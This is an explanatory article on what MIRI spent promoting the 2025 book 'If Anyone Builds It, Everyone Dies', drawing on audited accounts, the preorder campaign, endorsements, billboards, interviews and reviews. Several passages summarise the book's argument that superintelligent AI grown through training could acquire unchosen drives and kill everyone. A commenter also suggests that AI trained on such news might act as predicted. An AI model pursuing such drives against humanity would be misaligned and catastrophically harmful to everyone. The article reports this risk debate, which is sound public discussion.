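# MIRI's spending on publicity for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025)

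## MIRI, the book and what its publicity cost

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that warns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. In 2025 its communications team worked mainly on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI paid for part of the publicity with donated money. Its posts don't give a total for the launch, but its audited accounts for 2025 narrow the possible range considerably.

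MIRI was founded as the Singularity Institute with nearly the opposite aim, to build superintelligence. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, Soares and Yudkowsky recall that Yudkowsky took a year to realize that this would not automatically go well. For most of the next two decades, MIRI did technical research on how to build superintelligence without a catastrophe. It began to scale that research back in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023, because it had concluded that the research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", according to its December 2024 update. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the staff had grown more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, for a very long time. MIRI's communications strategy, published in 2024, states that its objective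 is to convince major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

The book presents this argument to general readers in about 60,000 words. Little, Brown and Company, part of Hachette, published it in the United States on September 16, 2025. The Bodley Head bought the UK and Commonwealth rights, according to The Bookseller's *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Part of their case is that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with drives nobody chose. They also think the world can still prevent extinction by stopping the race.

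### Why a nonprofit paid to promote a book

MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which shares the book's title, describes the book as a "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". Soares announced the book that spring in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, where he called it a "big push to get the world onto a different track" and wrote that MIRI was putting a lot of resources behind it. When a reader asked under the announcement whether the project needed money for advertising, someone replied on the project's behalf that it already had a "healthy budget".

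MIRI did not intend the book to make a profit. In its December 2025 fundraising post, after the book had become a New York Times bestseller, MIRI (2025) told donors that the book's core function was to raise an alarm and spur the world to action. A footnote adds that "the costs to produce and promote the book have far exceeded any income". This is the closest thing to a public statement of the launch's cost, but it gives no figure and covers writing and production as well as promotion.

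### The accounts for 2025

MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors signed on July 15, 2026, include a table of functional expenses that sorts spending by type (salaries, travel and so on) and by purpose. One purpose, Outreach, covers MIRI's communications work and some of its governance work, which deals with treaties and regulation. No line in the accounts names the book. The table below compares Outreach spending in 2025 and 2024, with the 2024 figures taken from MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), the audit for that year. The change column and the staff row are calculated from the audited figures.

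| Outreach spending | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (salaries, benefits, payroll taxes) | $1,598,977 | $2,151,546 | +$552,569 |
| Contractors | $100,906 | $988,832 | +$887,926 |
| Advertising | $250 | $350,208 | +$349,958 |
| Conferences | $27,543 | $162,200 | +$134,657 |
| Travel | $24,590 | $82,532 | +$57,942 |
| Office expenses | $5,432 | $68,699 | +$63,267 |
| Meals | $816 | $0 | −$816 |
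| Total | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 | +$2,045,503 |

Advertising is the clearest line item. Across the whole organization, MIRI spent $600 on it in 2023, $250 in 2024 and $350,309 in 2025, all but $101 of it under Outreach. MIRI launched the book in 2025, and the book was the only thing it had publicly said it would advertise. Some of the money may have gone to job advertisements or other projects, but most of it probably went to the book.

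The contractor line is larger and much harder to interpret. MIRI's *Form 990* for 2024, the public tax return that US nonprofits file each year, lists no contractor who earned more than $100,000 from MIRI. In 2025, Outreach alone paid contractors nearly $1M. That figure would include publicists and designers for the book, but also contractors for other outreach projects, and the audit doesn't separate them. A Form 990 has to name the five highest-paid contractors above $100,000 and describe their services, so the 2025 return is the most likely place to find out more.

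Spending on conferences and travel also rose, by about $193,000 combined. Launch events and the authors' trips could account for much of that increase, but so could meetings with policymakers, which MIRI was also holding more often. Some of those meetings were themselves about the book.

MIRI recorded income of $377,593 from book sales and royalties in 2025, up from $6,272 in 2024. The accounts do not break this down by title, but the 2024 figure suggests that anything else MIRI sells brings in very little.

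That number makes it possible to partly check the December footnote. Advertising alone cost slightly less than the book brought in, so for costs to have "far exceeded" income, MIRI must have counted much more than advertising, certainly contractors and probably staff time. Outreach's outside costs (everything in the table except staff) rose by $1.49M, about four times the book income. The footnote is therefore believable on the audited figures, if a fair part of that rise was for the book.

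### Why the totals mislead

Before the audit came out, the launch's cost could be estimated only from the increase in MIRI's overall spending between 2024 and 2025. MIRI spent $6.48M in 2024. (The Form 990 gives $6.51M, apparently because it counts about $28,000 of investment fees as an expense, while the audit deducts them from investment income.) In December 2025 MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M for the year, but the audited figure was $7.66M. The increase was therefore $0.6M based on MIRI's estimate, or $1.17M based on the audit.

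Neither number is the cost of the launch, because too much other spending changed at the same time. Research spending fell by $1.49M, two thirds of it salaries, as MIRI continued to wind down its older work. Management costs rose by $0.56M, more than half of it for rent, office expenses and depreciation, which is consistent with MIRI's move to a larger office. Across the organization, spending on staff fell by about $354,000, even though Outreach's share of it rose. An employee who stopped writing research papers and spent the summer arranging interviews would add to the cost of the launch without changing MIRI's total spending.

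The choice of base year also matters. MIRI spent $7.08M in 2023, including $0.95M on Outreach. Total spending in the year of the book was only $0.58M higher than in 2023, although Outreach spending had quadrupled.

In December 2025, MIRI gave a median projection of $8M for its 2026 budget, with expenses above $10M at the upper end. The $8M included $3.2M for Outreach, split into $2M for staff ("people costs") and $1.2M for projects ("program costs"). The $1.2M is a poor guide to what the launch cost, because it is a plan for the following year, when MIRI meant to produce less new material and to help other people raise the alarm with what it already had. The nearest audited equivalents for 2025 are $2.15M for staff and $1.65M for everything else, assuming that the auditors and MIRI sort costs in roughly the same way.

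The $1.65M may not all be book publicity. In its 2026 plan, MIRI expected $1.2M of Outreach projects in a year for which it had announced no new book, which suggests that heavy program spending is partly a result of its new strategy.

### What the launch may have cost

An estimate has to start from Outreach, and it depends on what one counts.

MIRI spent about $350,000 on advertising alone. This is the safest figure for paid promotion, but it is surely too low for the launch as a whole because it excludes every publicist MIRI paid as a contractor.

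Counting all the growth in Outreach's outside costs gives $1.49M, an estimate with errors in both directions. Some of the new money must have gone to things other than publicity, since MIRI also released a long online supplement to the book and a draft treaty in 2025, and any contractors who worked on those are counted in the same line. But MIRI had been working on the book for over a year when Soares announced it, so the 2024 figures already include some book costs, and subtracting them leaves out part of the project's total cost. For publicity alone, the amount left out is probably small, because most of a publicity campaign happens in the months around publication.

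The biggest unknown is how much staff time went into publicity. MIRI put the communications team at roughly seven full-time people in late 2025, counting the two authors, and wrote that they had spent substantial time preparing for publication, running the launch and giving interviews. It published no breakdown of their hours. Outreach's staff cost $2.15M in 2025, so each tenth of their time comes to about $215,000. Counting half of their time would add a little over $1M to the outside costs, while counting only the weeks around publication would add much less. The authors' interviews may not be a cost of the book at all, since MIRI now employs them to talk to the public about superintelligence.

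MIRI's entire Outreach spending in 2025 was $3.80M. The launch must have cost less than that in 2025, because Outreach had other work, unless MIRI booked some of the launch under management. Between $1M and $3M seems a reasonable guess for the launch with staff time included, but this is not MIRI's own figure.

### The publisher's money

Others besides MIRI paid for the book. A publisher ordinarily pays for printing, distribution and its own marketing, and none of that passes through MIRI's accounts. The publisher also pays the authors an advance, which the book's royalties then have to earn back. Soares and Yudkowsky say they put their whole advance into publicity. Royalties go to MIRI to repay it for the staff time and effort it invested. The authors' contract would let them share in the profits once MIRI has recovered most of its outlay, but MIRI had put in so much that they did not expect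 to "ever see a dime" unless the book far exceeded their expectations.

Neither the size of the advance nor how it was paid is public, so the estimate is incomplete. If the advance went through MIRI, the publisher's money funded part of the $350,309 of advertising, and donors paid less than the table suggests. If the authors or the publisher paid publicists directly, the whole campaign cost more than MIRI's accounts show.

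The $377,593 of book income could well include advance money. Publishers usually account for royalties only at intervals and hold them back until the advance has earned out, so that much in ordinary royalties would be surprising for a book that had been on sale for three and a half months. If so, the publisher's payment about equaled MIRI's whole advertising bill, and donors paid for the contractors and staff. Either way, subtracting the income from the $1.49M of extra outside costs leaves about $1.1M that had to come from other sources.

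### Whose money it was

The publicity money came mostly from past donations. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025 and lived on its reserves of unspent donations. In 2025 it took in $4.58M and spent $7.66M, covering the $3.07M gap from reserves. Investment returns made up $1.79M of the income. New contributions and grants came to about $2.3M, most of which seems to have come from the December fundraiser, three months after publication. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports much larger gifts, including $10M from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but these arrived later still and cannot have paid for the launch.

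MIRI credits its long break from fundraising to the support it received in 2020 and 2021. The largest single gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, whose tokens MIRI sold for $15.6M. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) explains that the donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5M of it in each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6M became available in 2025, the year the book came out, on a schedule the donor had set in 2021. MIRI's accounts are consistent with this schedule. They show $6.09M that MIRI could not yet use because of a time restriction at the end of 2024, and none a year later.

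The announcement mentions a limit on when the donation could be spent, but no requirement that it go to research or any other purpose. Private terms could have been stricter, but the audit is some evidence against that. It lists money tied to a particular project under that project's name, as with AI Impacts, but lists the $6.09M only as time-restricted.

The other large gifts are a bit less clear-cut. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4.4M in 2021. MIRI described this as one of the largest contributions to its "research program" and mentioned no condition. A year earlier, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $7.7M over two years. MIRI (2020) told its supporters that this and some smaller grants put it in a good position to "grow and support our research team". Open Philanthropy labeled the grant general support, for "ongoing research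 and activities" to reduce risks from advanced AI, which is broad enough to include a book. MIRI had budgeted the grant for 2020 and 2021, so little of it can have been left by 2025, though it did let other money accumulate.

MIRI had announced its change of direction at the start of 2024, well before it spent much on advertising, and none of this suggests that it broke a promise. Still, these donors gave to an organization that was describing itself as a research group, and part of their money went to publicists and advertisements. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024, which would have shown whether donors liked the new strategy, but dropped the idea because it had just over two years of reserves. In its update that December, it instead asked for donations and expressions of interest, and admitted that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its technical work would also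 want to fund communications and policy. A year later, after it had paid for the launch, it told donors that it still did not know.

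## The preorder campaign and the bestseller list

MIRI began promoting the book four months before it went on sale by asking people to preorder it. *Pre-Ordering Books Makes You More of a Citizen of Literature* explains that preorders can determine a book's first-week sales, because months of them count toward that week's total.

In his May announcement on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, Soares said the publisher had told him and Yudkowsky that first-week sales determine a book's rank on the bestseller list, which has a big effect on how many people read it. Early preorders also influence how many copies the publisher prints, and publishers and shops promote a book harder when they have a lot of stock. So Soares wanted people to order before the first printing in mid-June, or at least before the second in mid-July. The publisher thought 10,000 preorders would give the book a good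 chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be "a big deal".

Soares didn't explain how a place on the list brings in readers, but it probably does so partly through bookshops. A commenter on the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* wrote that shops give the list a decent amount of weight, but offered no evidence. The label is also useful in sales copy. Barnes & Noble's page for the book, for example, opens with "Instant New York Times bestseller".

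The link to press coverage is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on CNN and ABC News Live several days before their rank was public, so those bookings can't have depended on it, though a bestseller presumably makes an author easier to book.

One reader of the announcement asked why the authors were holding the book back until September if the threat was so close. A MIRI employee replied that this was about as fast as the publishing industry goes, and that a more typical schedule would have added 3 to 20 months. The employee also said MIRI expected a self-published book to reach a much smaller audience.

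### What MIRI did from May to September

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong built the book's website, where visitors could preorder the book and, later, read endorsements of it. Soares suggested that people who had been putting off telling friends and family what they thought about AI should do it that summer, especially if those friends were likely to preorder.

At least one MIRI employee outside the communications team encouraged people to preorder the book. In August, Peter Barnett (2025), writing in a personal capacity, posted *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers try to work out how to do the most good. He had used his own preorder as an occasion to talk to his parents about the risk of extinction from AI, and they had preordered too.

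MIRI also rewarded people for ordering early. At LessOnline, a conference for LessWrong readers, Soares held a question-and-answer session for people who had preordered the book. MIRI then used its newsletter to announce two online events, also for people who had preordered. On August 10, Soares would talk with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, and then take questions. Both authors would answer questions in a second session in September.

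In late August, MIRI (2025) advertised a giveaway on Bluesky. The giveaway, hosted on the book review site Goodreads, offered 50 advance hardcovers to readers in the United States. Free copies add nothing to first-week sales, so it was presumably meant to generate early reviews and word of mouth.

A footnote in Soares's announcement originally warned that bulk preorders "don't count, and in fact hurt". After reading it, a supporter who had just ordered ten copies decided to cancel. Soares's team softened the footnote, and MIRI later explained that orders of five to ten copies were generally fine, that nobody should buy copies purely to inflate the numbers, and that anyone who needed a large batch for an event should get in touch first. Barnett added that orders became risky at around 50 copies and that American preorders count most. The list's compilers keep their methods secret, and none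 of this advice came from them.

Some supporters had read that preorders hurt a book's standing on Amazon. MIRI and the publisher looked into it and concluded that people should buy the book when they thought of it, the sooner the better. People generally believed that hardcovers counted slightly more than other formats.

MIRI published no cost for the website, the events or the giveaway. When a reader of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked for project budgets, an employee replied that MIRI publishes only partial breakdowns, and only in some years, because it wants to stay free to try unusual things without justifying each one at length. The online events probably cost little beyond staff time.

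### The blurbs

The May announcement opened with three endorsements, from Urban, the actor Stephen Fry, and Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit. Soares asked readers with famous friends to help find more, preferably by May 30, while there was still time to print them on the book.

The next batch of blurbs surprised MIRI. It included the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier. It also included three people from national security: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Suzanne Spaulding, who used to run the US government's main cybersecurity agency; and Jon Wolfsthal, who advised the Obama administration on nuclear security. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, presented the new blurbs on LessWrong as a sign that the book was getting through to people,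 then asked again for preorders. The newsletter that advertised the online events also listed the blurbs.

Several of these blurbs recommend the book without endorsing its conclusion. Shanahan wrote that he was skeptical that AI's current path would lead to human extinction, but allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination. Spaulding told readers they didn't have to agree with the predictions to find the book worthwhile. Schneier thought that both skeptics and believers needed to understand the arguments.

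One LessWrong reader objected that the blurbs were almost no help in judging whether the book was good, because MIRI had used its connections to send it to famous people and then published the favorable answers. Another reader pointed out that job references are filtered in the same way and employers still learn from them. The critic replied that an applicant must choose references from a short list of people who know their work well, while a publisher can try a very long list of people who may know little about the subject. By then the critic had conceded that blurbs are some evidence, though very weak, and added that most people sensibly ignore the ones on the backs of books.

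The writer of the best reply agreed with most of this, including that the endorsements were very weak evidence about whether the book was correct. But people in AI safety had tried for years to get endorsements like these for their projects and had mostly failed, so the writer thought MIRI's success suggested that the topic had become more respectable. Others added that a title like this one makes strangers wonder whether the authors are cranks, and that a cover endorsement from a former chairman of the Federal Reserve quickly reassures them.

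The strength of the list of endorsements depends partly on how many people turned MIRI down, and MIRI gave only a rough answer about that. It said it had approached "not that many" people, mostly ones whose views on AI it didn't know, and had picked them because their endorsement would be helpful. Few reacted negatively. Some never replied, and MIRI acknowledged that a few of those might have read the book and disliked it.

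Bernanke's blurb also came partly through luck and acquaintance. Someone helping to collect endorsements plays board games online every week with a childhood friend, the son of a prominent economist. The friend got an advance copy, was hooked, and recommended it to Bernanke. This fits the critic's description of how MIRI found its endorsers, although Bernanke could still have said no.

### The rank and the sales

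On September 24, MIRI announced that the book had entered the New York Times lists at No. 7 in combined print and e-book nonfiction and No. 8 in hardcover nonfiction. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), a copy of the second list, shows the book as a new entry on the list dated October 5.

The New York Times dates its bestseller lists about two weeks after the sales week ends. *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025), dated September 21, ranks sales for the week ending September 6. By the same 15-day gap, the October 5 list covers the week ending September 20. The book came out on September 16, so its ranking on that list was based on five days of ordinary sales and four months of preorders.

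Neither MIRI nor the publisher has released a sales figure for the book, but trade rankings give an upper limit on its hardcover sales in the launch week. BookScan, which tracks print sales, supplies the bestseller lists in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly. The hardcover nonfiction top ten for that week (Publishers Weekly, 2025) doesn't include the book. David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth. A week later, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) listed McCullough's book at 5,988 copies for the week and 15,205 for the year so far. McCullough's book had therefore sold about 9,200 copies by the end of the launch week, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold fewer hardcovers than that during the week.

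This is consistent with eighth place at the Times, which ranks cookbooks and advice books separately. Five of the ten titles in Publishers Weekly's ranking were cookbooks or advice books. The book also made the list with fewer tracked hardcover sales than the 10,000 preorders that the publisher had said would give it a good chance, though preorders can be for any format. Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers*, which led the Times list, sold far more, about 37,000 hardcovers that week by the same subtraction.

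The book missed BookScan's top 25 in its second week, when the 25th-place title sold 3,694 copies. Its tracked American hardcover sales over the two weeks were therefore below about 12,900. Without a figure for either week, there's no way to tell how steeply sales fell after the preorders were filled.

Total sales were higher, possibly much higher, because these numbers leave out e-books, audiobooks and the British edition. *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the publisher of a political book announced more than 300,000 first-week sales across all formats, while BookScan tracked just under 78,000 hardcovers. The publisher's total also included orders it couldn't yet fill, so multiplying MIRI's ceiling by four would be a mistake.

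### How many buyers were already supporters

The rank alone doesn't show whether the book reached new people. Most of the appeals described above went to LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and MIRI's own newsletter, whose readers largely knew the argument already. A private session with the authors also appeals more to existing fans than to new readers. Bourgon reported that the strong early preorders had surprised some of the publisher's staff, but he didn't know how much of the early demand was a one-time boost.

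MIRI didn't publish a preorder count, although one reader suggested a public progress bar toward 20,000. Before publication, someone attributed a figure of about 5,000 preorders to one of the question-and-answer sessions, and this second-hand number was the only one in circulation. If it is roughly right and most of those orders were for American hardcovers, preorders made up more than half of the tracked hardcover sales in the launch week. Both conditions are uncertain, and some people who preordered had no earlier connection to MIRI, but existing supporters could plausibly account for a large part of the first-week sales.

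Around the time of publication, traders on Manifold's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list* (2025), a market that uses play money, gave the book a 72% chance. One trader guessed that there were at least 20,000 rationalists, as people in the community around LessWrong call themselves, and that they could probably buy enough copies on their own. But the trader worried that too many of them lived near San Francisco, because a guide for authors claimed that the Times wants sales spread across the country and across retailers. Another trader called the effort a coordinated attempt to manipulate the list. That seems too harsh, since asking for preorders is normal in publishing and MIRI told people not to buy copies they wouldn't use. But the campaign did aim to concentrate its supporters' purchases in the week that counted.

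Other books with a similar following have had mixed results. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which the effective altruism movement promoted heavily in 2022, reached No. 7 on the hardcover list, one place higher than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. According to a trader on Manifold, two other well-known books about the risks of AI and other catastrophes, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, never became Times bestsellers. A sympathetic community was evidently not enough to get those two on the list, though they may not have had a preorder campaign on this scale.

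## Advertising, media appearances and events

The preorder appeals went mostly to people who already followed MIRI. Billboards and subway posters could reach people who had never heard of it.

### The design competition

By July 3, MIRI was using its newsletter to recruit graphic designers for an advertising competition. MIRI published the rules in *IABIED* (2025), titled with the book's initials, and offered up to four prizes of $1,000. It wanted a billboard for San Francisco, a roughly square poster for the Washington or New York subways, and a "wildcard" such as a T-shirt or a book trailer. It said it might also pay $200 each for other useful designs. Entries closed on August 10, and designers kept the rights to their work.

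MIRI told entrants that a graphic that helped sell copies had a market value far above $1,000, and that the prize was a thank-you to people donating their skill. The valuation is plausible because most of the cost of a billboard is the space. If a clearer design made $100,000 worth of space 5% more effective, the design would be worth $5,000. Four $1,000 prizes would have come to about 1% of the roughly $350,000 that MIRI spent on advertising that year.

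The San Francisco billboard may not have come from the competition. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Media Kit, on the book's website, includes an image whose file name contains the words "SF Billboard FINAL" and the date 07.08.25, which is before the competition's deadline whether it means July 8 or August 7. MIRI may have picked an early entry, or it may have had its own design ready and used the competition to look for more.

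### Where the advertisements ran

The file's folder name mentions a "skyway" billboard, and the Skyway is the elevated stretch of Interstate 80 that leads to the Bay Bridge. According to a secondhand summary, the local news site SFGATE reported billboards for the book along Interstate 80. Together, the folder name and the SFGATE story make it likely that at least one billboard went up there, though the name alone shows only that MIRI prepared an advertisement.

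The best evidence that the book was advertised in Washington comes from *Why Is Washington DC Blanketed in Ads for the Defense Industry?* (Fedorov, 2026). Fedorov asked a think tank that supports defense technology what it thought of the military advertising in the city's Metro. Its spokesperson passed on a statement from one of its projects, which wanted more military ads and said the last thing the Metro needed was another ad for "some dumb book like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*". The complaint makes little sense unless the book had been advertised there.

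There is no similar evidence of posters in New York. MIRI had offered the subway prize for a design used in Washington, New York "or both", so it may not have decided on New York. The media kit also contains banner advertisements, in phone and desktop sizes, to run on the news site Semafor, but nothing shows whether they ran.

MIRI published no dates for any of this. When a reader asked whether the advertisements would run before or after publication, someone replied that the outdoor ones would be "about half and half" and declined to share more.

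Market prices give a rough idea of what MIRI could afford, though none of them is what MIRI itself paid. Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026) puts the best billboard spaces in San Francisco at up to $3M a year. At that rate, MIRI's entire advertising spending for 2025 would have paid for about six weeks on one billboard. Fedorov cites a 2023 estimate of $198,000, before fees, to take over the advertising space in the Pentagon station, the most expensive in the Washington system, for four weeks. The same amount of spending would have paid for about seven weeks there.

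MIRI must therefore have rented cheaper spaces or run its ads only briefly, unless someone else paid for part of the campaign or MIRI recorded part of the cost under contractors. It also faced competition for billboards in San Francisco, which has allowed no new ones since 2002. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) reports that billboard rental revenue there rose by about 30% between 2023 and 2025 and that advertisers wait many months for the most desirable locations.

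### The dispute over the message

Supporters posted draft designs under the announcement on LessWrong, and the discussion there turned into an argument about what MIRI should tell strangers.

One contributor, who had written a German book about the risk of extinction from AI, proposed a poster with a three-part message: superintelligence is close, it will kill everyone, and we must stop this. One of the handful of people choosing the advertisements suggested "may be close" instead, because "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" deliberately takes no strong stance on timing.

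The contributor objected that words like "may" weaken an advertisement. They argued that marketing works by giving people a reason to act now, and that most people still think of superintelligence as science fiction. "Close" also seemed to them vague enough to be safe, because most people would consider even 20 years close. They would rather convince 20 people that the danger was real and required immediate action than convince 100 who felt no urgency.

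The person choosing the advertisements replied that the public doesn't notice different levels of confidence, especially in an advertisement. MIRI is much surer of what superintelligence would do than of when it will arrive, but they thought people would dismiss the whole argument if a predicted date turned out to be wrong. They cited AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. AI 2027 flagged its uncertainty, but many people took the title as a prediction, and they warned that everyone raising concerns about AI could lose a lot of credibility in 2028 as a result. When asked directly, MIRI often says it would be surprised if superintelligence took more than 20 years unless AI development were halted.

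Another commenter also preferred the title's narrower claim, partly because each extra step in an argument loses some of the audience. This commenter thought MIRI should leave claims about dates to forecasters and stick to explaining what is at stake.

Both sides had a point, but they were partly talking about different goals. Urgency may well sell more books in September. MIRI, however, wanted people to still believe it years later, and for that the cautious wording seems better. The Metro's rules may have been another reason for caution. Fedorov reports that the transit authority bans advertisements intended to influence public policy, and "we must stop this" sounds much more like a political demand than the title of a book does. (The ban evidently didn't keep out the defense companies.)

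Other commenters worried that strangers wouldn't understand the advertisements. Someone had used AI to generate designs, including one with the slogan "This is not a metaphor". Some readers liked it, but others expected people either to take the title as a metaphor anyway or to wonder why anyone would. One reader thought big red letters on black would look like a poster for a horror film or a game, so the advertisement had to make it obvious that it was for a book. Another wanted a picture of the book with the words "in stores now", so that people could buy it in a shop without typing a web address into their phones.

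These worries were reasonable for Washington and New York. Michigan Public reports that many technology companies in San Francisco put up billboards that only engineers are meant to understand. Passersby there were therefore used to slogans they didn't understand. A plain sentence about everyone dying might have stood out, or people might have ignored it like the others.

One commenter begged MIRI not to write "will kill everyone", because AI systems trained on news about the billboards might learn to behave as people expected them to. Another replied that such self-fulfilling prophecies almost never happen. A third thought that if this was a real problem, AI companies should filter their training data rather than everyone else having to censor what they say about the future.

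### Interviews and videos

MIRI got much of its publicity without buying advertising. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) lists an edited excerpt from the book in The Atlantic and a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, who also interviewed him on the podcast Hard Fork. A Semafor journalist wrote about the book and interviewed both authors. Soares and Yudkowsky appeared together on CNN and ABC News Live, and Soares also went on Steve Bannon's War Room. NPR's Kaste (2025) featured Soares in a report on people who want to halt AI development.

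The longer interviews included The Ezra Klein Show, Sam Harris's Making Sense and the YouTube channel of the science educator Hank Green. Soares was the first guest on a relaunched podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in the episode *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). It came out the day after MIRI announced the book's place on the bestseller list, and its full title already described the book as a bestseller.

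These appearances mainly took staff time, but there was probably also a publicist's fee. In its release-day post, MIRI thanked "our publicist DEY", and getting authors onto programs like these is a large part of a publicist's job. MIRI didn't say who paid DEY, so the fee could be in MIRI's contractor costs or the publisher's budget.

There is no evidence that MIRI paid anyone to make a video about the book, though the contractor line in its accounts is too broad to rule out a payment. MIRI asked video creators to consider covering the book's ideas but offered no money. The closest it came to paying for a video was the competition's wildcard prize, which a book trailer could have won.

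According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), ControlAI, a British nonprofit that also warns about superintelligence, sponsored an episode of Green's show SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Green's interview with one of the book's authors was a separate, unsponsored video on his personal channel. Green told the newspaper that he took the authors' view seriously but leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

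In 2026, too late to help with the launch, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours released a video about the book on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its team interviewed Soares for five hours, filmed the extinction scenario at the center of the book, and explained where it disagreed with the authors. It also interviewed a sitting congressman and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The channel used its own staff and contractors, and its announcement mentions no money from MIRI.

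### Events and reading groups

On September 26, Jon Wolfsthal interviewed Soares at a branch of the bookshop Politics and Prose in Washington, and Soares then took questions and signed copies. Wolfsthal works on global risks at the Federation of American Scientists and had already endorsed the book. A month later Soares gave a talk at Manny's, a venue in San Francisco. Bay Area Science (2025) listed tickets at $18, or $9 to watch online. Events like these reach few people directly, but a small audience in Washington can include people who work on policy, whom MIRI particularly wanted to reach.

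MIRI also published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to coordinate facilitators, and possibly supply copies of the book, for groups that applied. It didn't say how many groups applied or how many copies it gave away, so the cost is unknown.

### The reviews

In its December fundraising post, MIRI described journalists' reactions as often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

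A Forbes reviewer praised the book's parables and came away "far more concerned" than before opening it. MIRI quoted this on Bluesky, where it chose which reviews to quote. A commenter under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quoted at length from Clara Collier's much harsher review in the magazine Asterisk. Collier granted that the book was more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier writing, but found it less coherent.

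The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives Soares about half the credit for turning Yudkowsky's "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity" into something a popular audience could read. Collier, who rejected the book's argument, partly agreed. Making the book readable is an achievement, since it was meant for the general public, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

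### Why the advertising can't take the credit

MIRI reported in December that interviews with the authors had received millions of views. It didn't break that figure down by program, and there's no good way to tell how many of the views, if any, came from the advertisements.

Most of the views probably came from the hosts' existing audiences, which Green, Klein and Harris would have reached with or without a billboard beside a San Francisco highway. An existing audience can make a large difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million.

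Reviewers and producers also had other reasons to be interested. Yudkowsky was already well known, and Time had put him on its 2023 list of influential people in AI. Before the book came out, the Guardian had listed it among the biggest of the autumn. The publisher and the publicist were presumably sending copies to journalists, as they would for any major title. A billboard might have prompted an editor to assign a review, but no editor has said so.

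In a newsletter, MIRI (2026) credited the community instead, writing that the book might never have made the bestseller list without their help. This was partly flattery, since MIRI was asking the same people to buy tickets for a documentary about AI, but it fits the evidence from the preorder campaign.

It is also unclear whether the people MIRI most wanted to reach notice such advertisements. A former assistant secretary of the Air Force told Fedorov that officials "definitely notice" the defense industry's advertising in the Metro. But several congressional staffers said their bosses, who sit on defense committees, had never seen it, even though the industry advertises far more than MIRI could have afforded to.

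MIRI could have learned more by giving each advertisement its own web address, or by comparing book sales in cities with and without advertisements. It has published no such data, and in December it was still looking for someone to measure which kinds of communication worked. A comparison between cities would have been hard to interpret because many of MIRI's supporters live near San Francisco, and Soares was giving talks there and in Washington.

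## Whether the spending achieved its aims

In its December 2025 fundraising post, MIRI wrote that its end goal was not media coverage but a world in which people understand the basic situation and respond to it adequately. It thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but it saw promising signs. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2025) was less guarded and called the launch "a success", citing the book's place on the bestseller list, its selection by Audible and The New Yorker as one of the year's best books, and praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. These are all measures of attention, which the fundraising post treats as a means to MIRI's end goal.

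### The signs MIRI reported

MIRI's broadest claim was that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence. MIRI didn't count articles, and a count would have to be compared with earlier coverage, because the idea was already prominent in the news in 2023. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode about Soares and the book, starts from the opposite premise. Its introduction recalls the open letter in which more than 30,000 people demanded a pause in AI development, then claims that people "just stopped talking about the end of the world". Both claims are impressions, and both sources had some incentive to make them, since a podcast host benefits if a guest's topic sounds neglected and MIRI benefits if its publicity seems to have worked.

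MIRI also thought that ideas from the book, such as AI being "grown, not crafted", were spreading in public debate. This could have been better evidence, since a distinctive phrase is easier to trace than a general worry, but MIRI didn't report how often anyone used the phrase.

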